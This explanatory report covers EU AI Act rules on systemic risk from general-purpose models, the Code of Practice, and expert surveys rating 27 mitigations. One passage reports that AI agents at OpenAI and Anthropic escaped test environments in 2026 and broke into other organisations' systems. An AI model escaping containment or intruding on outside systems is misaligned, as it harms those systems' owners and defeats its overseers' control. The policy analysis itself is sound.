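# Expert ratings of mitigations for systemic risks from general-purpose AI

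## Systemic risk in EU law and the Code of Practice

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop the AI models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help them comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its longest chapter covers "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In August 2024, while the Commission was preparing for the Code to be drafted, 76 experts rated 27 measures against such risks in a survey by Uuk and colleagues. Many of those measures also appear in some form in the Code.

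### General-purpose AI models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it regulates particular uses of AI. It bans some, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for others, such as screening job applicants. The Commission proposed this approach in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it had no obvious place for a model that can write poems, contracts and computer programs. Legislators added separate rules for such models during the negotiations.

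*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems or applications. Such a model has usually learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, predicting parts of the data (such as the next word of a text) without labels from human annotators. A chatbot is a general-purpose AI *system*, and the model is a component of it. The definition excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, an exception that became important in 2026.

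A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or commissions one, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The rules apply whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever it is based, so they also cover American and Chinese developers.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless their model carries systemic risk.

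### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the many products that contain it.

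High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, so the category changes as models advance. In a Q&A about the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. On a strict reading, even a serious harm is not a systemic risk if any older and weaker model could cause it just as easily.

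None of this names a particular danger. For examples one has to turn to *Recital 110*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act (the institute is a nonprofit that works on risks from AI). Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles; they guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. The examples in this one range widely:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, such as lower barriers to designing or acquiring a weapon
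- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- loss of control, where a model does not act as people intended, and models that copy themselves or train other models
- interference with critical infrastructure
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and breaches of privacy that threaten democratic values and human rights
- chain reactions in which one event harms a whole city, field of activity or community

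The recital also lists factors that affect the level of risk, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its provider releases it, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. Providers can control many of these factors, so mitigation measures can target them.

### The compute threshold

"High-impact capabilities" are hard to measure directly, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

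A common rule of thumb gives an idea of the scale. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the line at roughly 17 trillion tokens.

According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may contest the presumption by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises on enforcement.

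The fixed compute threshold is somewhat at odds with a definition that tracks the most advanced models. As training runs grow, more models pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations without being among the most advanced, while better algorithms let capable models stay below the threshold. The Act leaves the Commission to correct this by amending the threshold or adding other indicators when necessary.

### What providers of these models must do

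A provider whose model carries systemic risk has four further duties, which appear in *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use
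3. track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, without undue delay
4. ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

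Article 55 states these duties only briefly. It does not list acceptable evaluations, set a level of risk at which a provider must stop, or explain what "adequate" cybersecurity means, and it does not mention outside auditors or whistleblowers. A company may therefore be unable to tell from the article whether its practices are good enough. The Code is meant to supply the missing detail.

### The Code and why providers sign it

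The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk, and it turns the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments. Signatories commit to:

1. write, apply and update a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how they manage systemic risk
2. identify the systemic risks of each model, always including CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation
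3. analyse each risk through evaluations, scenarios and estimates of likelihood and severity
4. decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that they have set in advance
5. put technical safeguards in place throughout the model's life
6. protect the model against theft and unauthorised access
7. give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies releasing the model
8. assign responsibility for systemic risk inside the company and promote a healthy risk culture
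9. track and report serious incidents
10. keep further records, and publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports where necessary

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the Commission has requested) replaces it. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has the same duties but must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* describes the benefit of signing as less administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. However, following a code does not create a legal presumption that the provider conforms to the Act, whereas complying with a harmonised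 standard does.

More than 25 companies have signed the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the first published list of signatories.

### How the Code came about

The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code of Practice, and thirteen independent experts wrote the text. The Office opened a public consultation in summer 2024 and then set up four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and governance risk mitigation. The experts served as chairs and vice-chairs. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including AI developers, academics, civil society organisations and national authorities.

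The chairs produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out in July 2025, more than two months late and only about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

### Where the law stands now

The duties of Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2027 to comply, as Agence Europe reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The Commission could not impose penalties for the first year. The AI Office instead held technical compliance dialogues, as the European Commission calls them in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and these remain the Office's preferred first step.

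Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models became possible on 2 August 2026. The AI Office alone enforces these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), whereas national authorities share the work on other parts of the Act. In the Commission's edition of the Act, Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation measures and, where necessary, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

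The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or, for providers with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A provider can be fined for negligence, and also for giving a misleading answer to a request for information. The provider has a right to a hearing first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In July 2026, a package of amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not its rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that it would start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August as planned.

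The EU's rules may soon face their first serious test. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

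Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed, and the text alone does not seem to settle the question. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research activities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in its incident was a research model for internal use only. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models which never reach the public may still fall under the Act. Article 55 gives that view some support, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. But Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose models, and the definition of such a model excludes those still in research before release.

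### Why ask experts

Hardly any of this system was operating in summer 2024. The chapter on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, according to the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The AI Office therefore had no Model Reports or Article 55 incident reports to study. Some companies had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks or invited outside testers, but only recently and each in its own way, so there was little basis for working out which measures prevented harm.

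More time would not have solved the problem entirely either. Some of the harms in Recital 110, such as a biological attack with help from an AI model, are rare or have never happened. If a company submits to an audit and no attack follows, that is very weak evidence that the audit worked, because an attack was unlikely anyway. There are more cases of discrimination and disinformation to count, but it is hard to separate the effect of one measure from everything else a provider does.

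The drafters still had to choose measures by May 2025, the deadline set by the Act. Specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity, discrimination or AI safety could at least draw on experience with similar measures in their own fields. A survey could collect their judgements within weeks and show which measures they expected to work and where they disagreed, but it could not establish whether they were right.

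## How the 2024 survey of 76 experts was made

By 2024, companies, governments and researchers had proposed many ways to make general-purpose models safer, but hardly anyone had compared them systematically. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) wanted to fill this gap in time for the Code. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, they asked specialists in several fields which measures would reduce the systemic risks covered by the AI Act, and why.

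Three of the six authors (Risto Uuk, Annemieke Brouwer and Tim Schreier) worked at the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for stricter rules on AI. Uuk was also affiliated with KU Leuven in Belgium, where Valeria Pulignano worked. Noemi Dreksler worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford University. Bommasani also took part in drafting the Code, which the authors describe as entirely unrelated to the survey. The affiliations matter mainly because the authors chose both the measures and the experts.

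### From a long list to 37 measures

The authors started with a narrative literature review, in which researchers read widely and select by their own judgement instead of following a fixed search protocol. They drew on academic papers, company safety policies, government guidance and *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 survey of 51 experts. This gave them a long list of candidates. To shorten it, they asked whether each measure:

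- addresses key drivers of systemic risk
- has a plausible connection to reducing that risk
- has had experts' support for similar risks in the past
- fits standard risk-management practice
- has worked in related contexts
- targets a bottleneck or weak point in risk management
- is neither too general nor too specific
- is already in use at some companies but not across the industry

These criteria were guides, and the authors acknowledge that they relied on subjective judgement. The selection probably raised the ratings of all the measures, because the experts saw only those that the authors already considered promising. The list included no deliberately weak measure to test whether respondents would reject one. The last criterion also favoured existing practices over ideas that no company had tried.

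### The pilot

On 14 June 2024 the authors held a workshop at the conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research centre in California. Before the workshop, 15 attendees rated 37 measures. The participants' institutions included MIT, UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind. They judged how effective each measure was likely to be over the next five years if it were implemented comprehensively and well.

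The five highest-rated measures were:

1. intolerable risk thresholds, meaning red lines that trigger a halt
2. more investment in safety relative to capabilities
3. risk assessments before deployment
4. third-party model audits
5. whistleblower protections

Labels for AI-generated content ranked last. Just above them were restrictions on deepfakes, a rule that at least two people must approve critical decisions, automatic access limits for users with a history of misuse, and ethics reviews. One participant wrote of ethics reviews that "recent events at OpenAI indicate how ineffective these can be". No measure was rated "extremely effective" by a majority of participants. In the workshop, participants argued that providers would need a combination of measures and that outsiders should oversee them, since companies have an interest in judging themselves leniently.

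The authors then revised the list. A comparison of the two versions shows that they merged incident reporting with the sharing of security information, and staged release before open-sourcing with staged deployment in general. They combined five measures (internal audits, chief risk officers, board risk committees, ethics reviews and two-person approval) into one called "risk-focused governance structures". Six others, including deepfake restrictions and content labels, no longer appear, at least under their old names. They added external assessment of a company's testing procedure and the sharing of safety cases.

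Some of these changes affect how much one can trust the later ratings. Ethics reviews and two-person approval ranked near the bottom of the pilot but returned as parts of a larger package, and the package's single rating doesn't show which parts the experts valued. Deepfake restrictions and content labels, among the few measures on the list aimed directly at disinformation, were dropped after a vote by 15 people at an AI safety conference, so the main survey's specialists in democratic processes could not rate them.

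The pilot seems to have improved other items. One participant commented that thresholds would be effective "if identified by legitimate 3rd parties", and in the final version a standards body or regulator sets them.

### The 27 measures

Uuk and colleagues present the final measures as a single list. Grouped by kind, and with their descriptions shortened, they are:

| Kind | Measure | What the provider would do |
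|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and thresholds | Pre-development risk assessments | Forecast a model's capabilities and risks before training it |
| | Pre-deployment risk assessments | Assess foreseeable misuse and test for dangerous capabilities before release |
| | Intolerable risk thresholds | Monitor the model against a third party's red lines and stand ready to halt development and deployment |
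| Outside scrutiny | Third-party pre-deployment model audits | Give governments or independent auditors enough access to judge the model's safety |
| | External assessment of testing procedure | Let an outside firm check how well the company runs its own dangerous-capability tests |
| | Vetted researcher access | Open the model to public-interest researchers and protect good-faith testing from legal threats |
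| | Advanced model access for vetted external researchers | Let researchers go deeper, for example by inspecting the model's internals or training data |
| | Bug bounty programs | Reward people who report vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities |
| Changes to the model | Data curation | Filter high-risk content out of the training data |
| | Harmlessness training | Train the model, for instance on human feedback, to avoid unsafe behaviour |
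| | Adversarial robustness | Train the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards |
| | Unlearning techniques | Remove specific harmful capabilities, such as pathogen design |
| Limits on release and use | Deploying powerful models in stages | Start with few users and applications, and widen access as confidence grows |
| | Fine-tuning restrictions | Limit or closely monitor further training of the model by others |
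| | Capability restrictions | Limit risky functions such as long autonomous tasks or web browsing |
| | Know-your-customer (KYC) screenings | Check customers' identity before giving them access to models with high misuse potential |
| | Prohibiting high-stakes applications | Ban such uses in the usage policy and enforce the ban |
| | Input and output filtering | Monitor prompts and answers for dangerous content |
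| Organisation and security | Risk-focused governance structures | Set up bodies such as a board risk committee, an ethics board and an internal audit team |
| | Whistleblower protections | Protect staff who report concerns and avoid agreements that silence them |
| | Safety vs. capabilities investments | Devote a significant fraction of staff and computing power to safety |
| | Safety drills | Practise the emergency response plan regularly |
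| | Advanced information security | Protect model weights, the numbers that training produces, from outsiders and insiders |
| Disclosure | Safety incident reports and security information sharing | Report harms, near misses and cyber threats to governments and other suitable parties |
| | Sharing safety cases | Tell a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions (as printed) |
| | Transparent governance structures | Tell a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions |
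| | Pre-registration of large training runs | Register very large planned training runs with a state body |

The paper itself gives identical descriptions of "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures", which looks like a copying error. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the sources cited in the paper for "sharing safety cases" are about safety cases in that sense.

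The respondents probably saw a description of safety cases different from the printed one. Their comments mention an exception for proprietary information, which the printed description does not contain. They also rated safety cases differently from transparent governance structures. For risks to critical sectors, 21% strongly agreed that safety cases would be effective, compared with 33% for transparent governance structures. The missing text may have come from a pilot measure called "publishing risk assessments", which had such an exception, but this is a guess. It is hard to tell exactly what wording the respondents were rating for safety cases.

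### The questions

The main survey opened with the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and its compute threshold. It listed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and a version of Gemini as examples of models above the threshold. These were leading models in August 2024 but far less capable of working autonomously than those of late 2026.

The authors divided the Act's systemic risks into four categories:

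- disruptions of critical sectors, including through cyberattacks
- negative effects on democratic processes, such as elections and public debate
- CBRN risks and other serious risks to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

The survey has no separate category for loss of control, although Recital 110 and the Code both include it. It therefore has no direct ratings of measures against this risk, even though AI safety specialists were the largest group of respondents.

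For each of the 27 measures, respondents judged whether its implementation by providers "would effectively reduce the following systemic risks". They answered separately for each of the four risk categories, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which came to 108 ratings per person. They could also choose "I don't know", or "not feasible" if the science or technology was too immature for robust implementation. High cost or political resistance did not count as grounds for "not feasible".

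The agreement rate is the share of all 76 respondents who answered "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree". An answer of "I don't know" therefore lowers the rate as much as disagreement does. About 30% of respondents chose "I don't know" for unlearning techniques against disruptions of critical sectors, so the low agreement rate there partly reflects unfamiliarity.

The rate also does not measure how much a risk would fall. The authors adopted the Act's definition of risk but did not say how large a reduction had to be for a measure to count as effective. A respondent certain that a measure would help a little may tick "strongly agree", while another who sees a fair chance of a large benefit may tick "somewhat agree".

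A further question goes some way towards correcting this. The respondents picked the combination of ten measures that they thought would reduce systemic risks most, which forced them to leave out 17 that they might also have liked. They did not rank the ten or give separate answers for each risk. If everyone picked exactly ten, the average top-ten selection must be

10 ÷ 27 ≈ 37%

whatever the experts believe. A measure that 40% selected is thus only slightly more popular than average. The question also concerns combinations, so a respondent could leave out a good measure because another already did much the same job, as might happen with two kinds of researcher access.

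### The assumption of a competent regulator

Uuk and colleagues gave the experts the same instruction for the ratings, the top-ten question and the request for further ideas: "Assume the measure is legally required, well-executed, and overseen by a competent regulator." They wanted the experts to judge each measure's inherent value separately from problems of implementation and enforcement.

The instruction gives respondents a common assumption, which makes their answers easier to compare. Without it, one respondent might picture a thorough audit by independent specialists while another pictured a consultant with a checklist, and they could give opposite ratings without disagreeing about audits. A common assumption was also useful because nobody knew in summer 2024 how well the AI Office would enforce the rules.

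But it also makes every rating conditional. Suppose that a measure has probability *p* of being well run, and that it reduces a risk by *G* if so and by *B* if not. The reduction to expect is then

*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *B*

and the respondents rated only *G*. This can change the order of the measures as well as their level. Take two invented cases with a 30% chance of good execution. Measure A would cut a risk by 40% if well run but by only 5% if badly run, so the expected cut is 15.5%. Measure B would cut it by 25% or 20%, which gives 21.5%. Under the survey's instruction A looks better, though a regulator who doubts that companies will cooperate should prefer B.

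The problem is probably worst for measures that depend on someone's skill and independence. An audit is of little use if the auditor lacks access or wants to keep the client, and incident reports help only if someone reads them and acts. A technical safeguard can also be badly built, but the provider can at least test it without waiting for a capable regulator.

It is also doubtful that all respondents followed the instruction, because many of their comments concern the problems they were told to assume away. Some feared that outside evaluations would become "rubber stamps", or that assessments before training would turn into "security theatre". Several thought that the value of a risk assessment would depend heavily on who conducted it. Some respondents may therefore have lowered their ratings to allow for poor execution while others did not, and the published figures don't distinguish between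 the two.

The legal part of the assumption only partly fits the EU's system, because the Code is voluntary. The authors list the whole assumption among the study's limitations and recommend research on practical obstacles, such as limited resources and regulatory capacity. A later expert study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), instead used a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations".

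### Who answered

The researchers selected 303 people for their influential publications, leadership roles in professional organisations or participation in major AI conferences. They found these people through Google Scholar, papers they considered influential, recommendations from colleagues and their professional networks. A purposive sample like this can be good for reaching people who know the subject, but it is not a random sample of all AI experts, and there is no agreed register from which to draw one.

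Of the 303, 76 completed the survey, a response rate of 25%. The composition of the group changed somewhat between invitation and response:

| Group | Share of those invited | Share of respondents | Approximate number of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 37.6% | 40.8% | 31 |
| Non-profit sector | 34.0% | 39.5% | 30 |
| Industry | 17.2% | 7.9% | 6 |
| Other sectors | 11.2% | 11.8% | 9 |
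| AI safety | 35.6% | 38.2% | 29 |
| Discrimination and bias | 16.8% | 18.4% | 14 |
| Democratic processes | 21.1% | 17.1% | 13 |
| CBRN risks | 14.2% | 15.8% | 12 |
| Critical infrastructure | 12.2% | 10.5% | 8 |

The first four rows divide the respondents by employer and the other five by expertise.

The survey's clearest weakness is the low response from industry, where only six of the about 52 people on the list answered. The authors concede that they may have missed practical knowledge of implementation, including what is technically feasible. People inside AI companies also know best which measures exist on paper but are ignored in practice. But they may have reasons to rate burdensome requirements low, so including more of them would not necessarily have made the results more accurate.

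Uuk and colleagues also suspect that academics and people in non-profits take a more theoretical or cautionary view, and that those most worried about AI were more likely to reply. They are not confident in these explanations because the sample is small. AI safety specialists already made up more than a third of those invited, so their large share of the sample mostly reflects who was invited rather than who replied. An evaluator for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, similarly criticized the 2023 survey in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) for probably having too many "safety-minded respondents".

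Every respondent could rate every measure against all four risks, and the published agreement rates pool their answers. Only about eight of the 76 worked on critical infrastructure, so the rates for critical sectors come mostly from people with other specialities. Those people could choose "I don't know" but did not have to. Looking at the eight alone would not help much, because one person's answer would move the result by 12.5 percentage points.

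Each expert in the full sample accounts for 1.3 percentage points. A random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way for an agreement rate near 50%. That margin does not strictly apply to a purposive sample, and it does not cover bias from who was invited and who replied. It is still a good reason not to read much into a gap of two or three points between measures.

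The respondents were also less international than hoped. About 41% lived in the United States, 25% in the EU and 22% in the United Kingdom, and the other nine people lived elsewhere. A quarter of respondents were senior, compared with a third of those invited, and 92% had relevant publications.

### How the authors handled the comments

Respondents could explain their ratings in their own words, and their comments filled about 120 pages. The researchers read the comments and also used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, to find initial patterns and shorten the summaries. They say they checked the material thoroughly but might have missed mistakes, since such models sometimes invent things. Claude 3.5 was also one of the models the survey named as within its scope.

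The summaries also rarely give numbers, which is a bigger difficulty for the reader. They attribute most points to "several" or "multiple" experts, which could mean four people or twenty. Readers can learn from the comments why someone might doubt a measure, but not how many of the 76 experts shared that doubt.

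## Other expert panels that judged mitigations

The 2024 survey's ratings don't show how far each risk would fall or how likely the measures are to be carried out well. Three other expert studies from 2024 to 2026 bear on those questions. In the largest, 272 experts judged how severe the harms from AI would be with and without a general effort to reduce them. In another, experts estimated the probability of a deadly epidemic with and without particular safeguards. In the third, a smaller European panel judged which policies were desirable and which were likely. None of the three includes ratings for a long list of individual measures, so they are little help in checking the 2024 survey's ranking of its 27 measures.

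### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a Delphi study, which is a survey in several rounds where participants see one another's answers and reasons and may then revise their own. Alexander Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the study between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Some were invited, and others volunteered through a public form. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, and nine worked at frontier AI companies.

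The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and job losses. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each. They distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. These are the anchors for two of the ten areas of harm:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
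|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

A "catastrophe" on this scale can be purely financial, so the probabilities below are less startling than they first appear. The scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophic losses after a pilot but left the level below unchanged. They raised it because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

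The experts answered under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further mitigations specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The researchers didn't define these efforts further because a more specific description, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored people on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They concede that experts may have imagined different packages of policies.

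One participant's comments on discrimination show how the answers work. Under business as usual, this expert put 70% on substantial harm and 30% on severe harm. Mean severity is the average level weighted by these probabilities:

0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 = 3.3

For the other scenario the expert had in mind bias audits, more diverse training data, human oversight and basic regulatory compliance, and gave 60% to substantial and 20% to severe harm. If the remaining 20% went to minor harm, mean severity would be

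0.60 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.20 × 2 = 3.0

The expert's explanation was that mitigation would be uneven and poorly enforced, and that competitive pressure would lead some companies to get around it.

### How far the expected harm fell

Across the panel, mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, with a median fall of 0.44. In money, each level covers roughly a hundredfold range. If one reads the scale that way, a fall of 0.44 would make a typical loss about an eighth as large. The average loss would probably shrink much less, because it depends mostly on the rare catastrophes at the top of the scale.

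The expected probability of catastrophe fell as follows for four of the risks that the panel considered most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | about 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | about 39% |
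| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | about 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from a model's abilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself, whether from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI as a tool. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems.

The intervals measure how much the panel's average might vary with a different draw of similar experts, not how close the experts are to the truth. They are also wide enough to matter for the claim that risk would fall by less than half. The interval for dangerous capabilities extends to 26.4%, and a fall from there to 12% would be more than half. The claim is probably still fair, since the same people answered for both scenarios and a more worried panel would have given higher figures for both.

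The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. When the researchers compared each expert's two answers, the fall in estimated severity was statistically significant for every risk. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone asked to estimate a harm without mitigation and then with it will feel some pressure to make the second number lower.

The probability of catastrophe fell most, in percentage points, for risks that started high. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives three possible reasons, which the study's design cannot distinguish: these risks may be easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or their probabilities may have had more room to fall.

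Even with pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The last three are not among the examples in Recital 110, and hardly any of the 27 measures in the 2024 survey address them. Saeri and colleagues say these three persist in large part because of market structure, which a developer's safety team cannot change.

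The absolute figures warrant some caution because the participants were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and each answered only for risks in their own field. The researchers note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do.

### Agreement and the size of a reduction

"Most experts agree that the measure is effective" and "experts expect the risk to fall by less than half" can both be true. An agreement rate counts the people who expect a worthwhile reduction, whereas the Delphi study asked how large the reduction would be. The two can even put measures in a different order. Take a risk that stands at 20%, a panel of 100 experts and two invented measures:

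| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who expect a reduction | 90, who think the risk would fall to 12% | 50, who think the risk would fall to 2% |
| Experts who expect no change | 10 | 50 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 50% |
| Average expected risk | 12.8% | 11% |

Measure A has a much higher agreement rate, but measure B has the larger expected effect. A regulator who could adopt only one would have a reason to look beyond agreement rates and ask the 50 experts who are optimistic about B what they know.

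Agreement in the 2024 survey was often high, reaching 91% for incident reporting against one of the four risks. It would be wrong to conclude from the Delphi figures that the survey's respondents were too optimistic, because the two studies asked about different things. Pragmatic mitigations are a bundle, and the result does not show which parts of it matter. Suppose that a package contained 27 independent measures and that each removed just 2.2% of the risk left by the others. The total cut would be

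1 − 0.978²⁷ ≈ 45%

which is close to the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. One strong measure and 26 useless ones could produce the same total.

The starting points also differ, because by September 2025 the Code had been published and the duties of Article 55 already applied. An expert who counted these as business as usual would have estimated only the effect of further efforts. The 2024 survey's respondents could assume good execution, so they had reason to be more generous than people who were picturing a realistic compromise.

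Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which mitigations would work, and propose a separate Delphi study to rate mitigations on effectiveness and tractability. Such a study would come much closer to testing the 2024 ratings. A survey of 166 experts covers only one kind of measure, risk thresholds.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

For biological risk, some estimates do depend on specific safeguards. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Everyone estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts (59%) knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to a summary memo by the Forecasting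 Research Institute, which ran the study.

The researchers then asked how this probability would change under various conditions. The median expert's answers included:

| Condition | Probability of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One set of safeguards would require AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download the weights, and to protect them against jailbreaks. Under the other set, major economies would legally require companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen customers and orders for signs of danger.

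Together, the safeguards cut the probability by about two thirds, from 1.25% to 0.4%. They also removed most of the increase that the experts attributed to AI:

(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%

These figures are calculated from group medians, so they do not describe any one expert's answer. They are still far more encouraging than the Delphi result for weapons and cyberattacks. The difference may come partly from the narrower question put to the biology experts. They considered one route to harm and safeguards that block it at two points, while the Delphi panel considered cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and much else, with mitigation described only vaguely as cost-effective effort.

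Only part of the reduction could be attributed to providers of AI models, because DNA screening happens at other companies, which the Code does not cover. Keeping all advanced models proprietary would also go further than any of the 27 measures in the 2024 survey, which included staged release and limits on fine-tuning but no ban on publishing weights. The study still supports the general idea that safeguards on models work better alongside controls elsewhere.

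There is some evidence on how far to trust such numbers. The same experts put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and most did not expect AI to do so before 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025.

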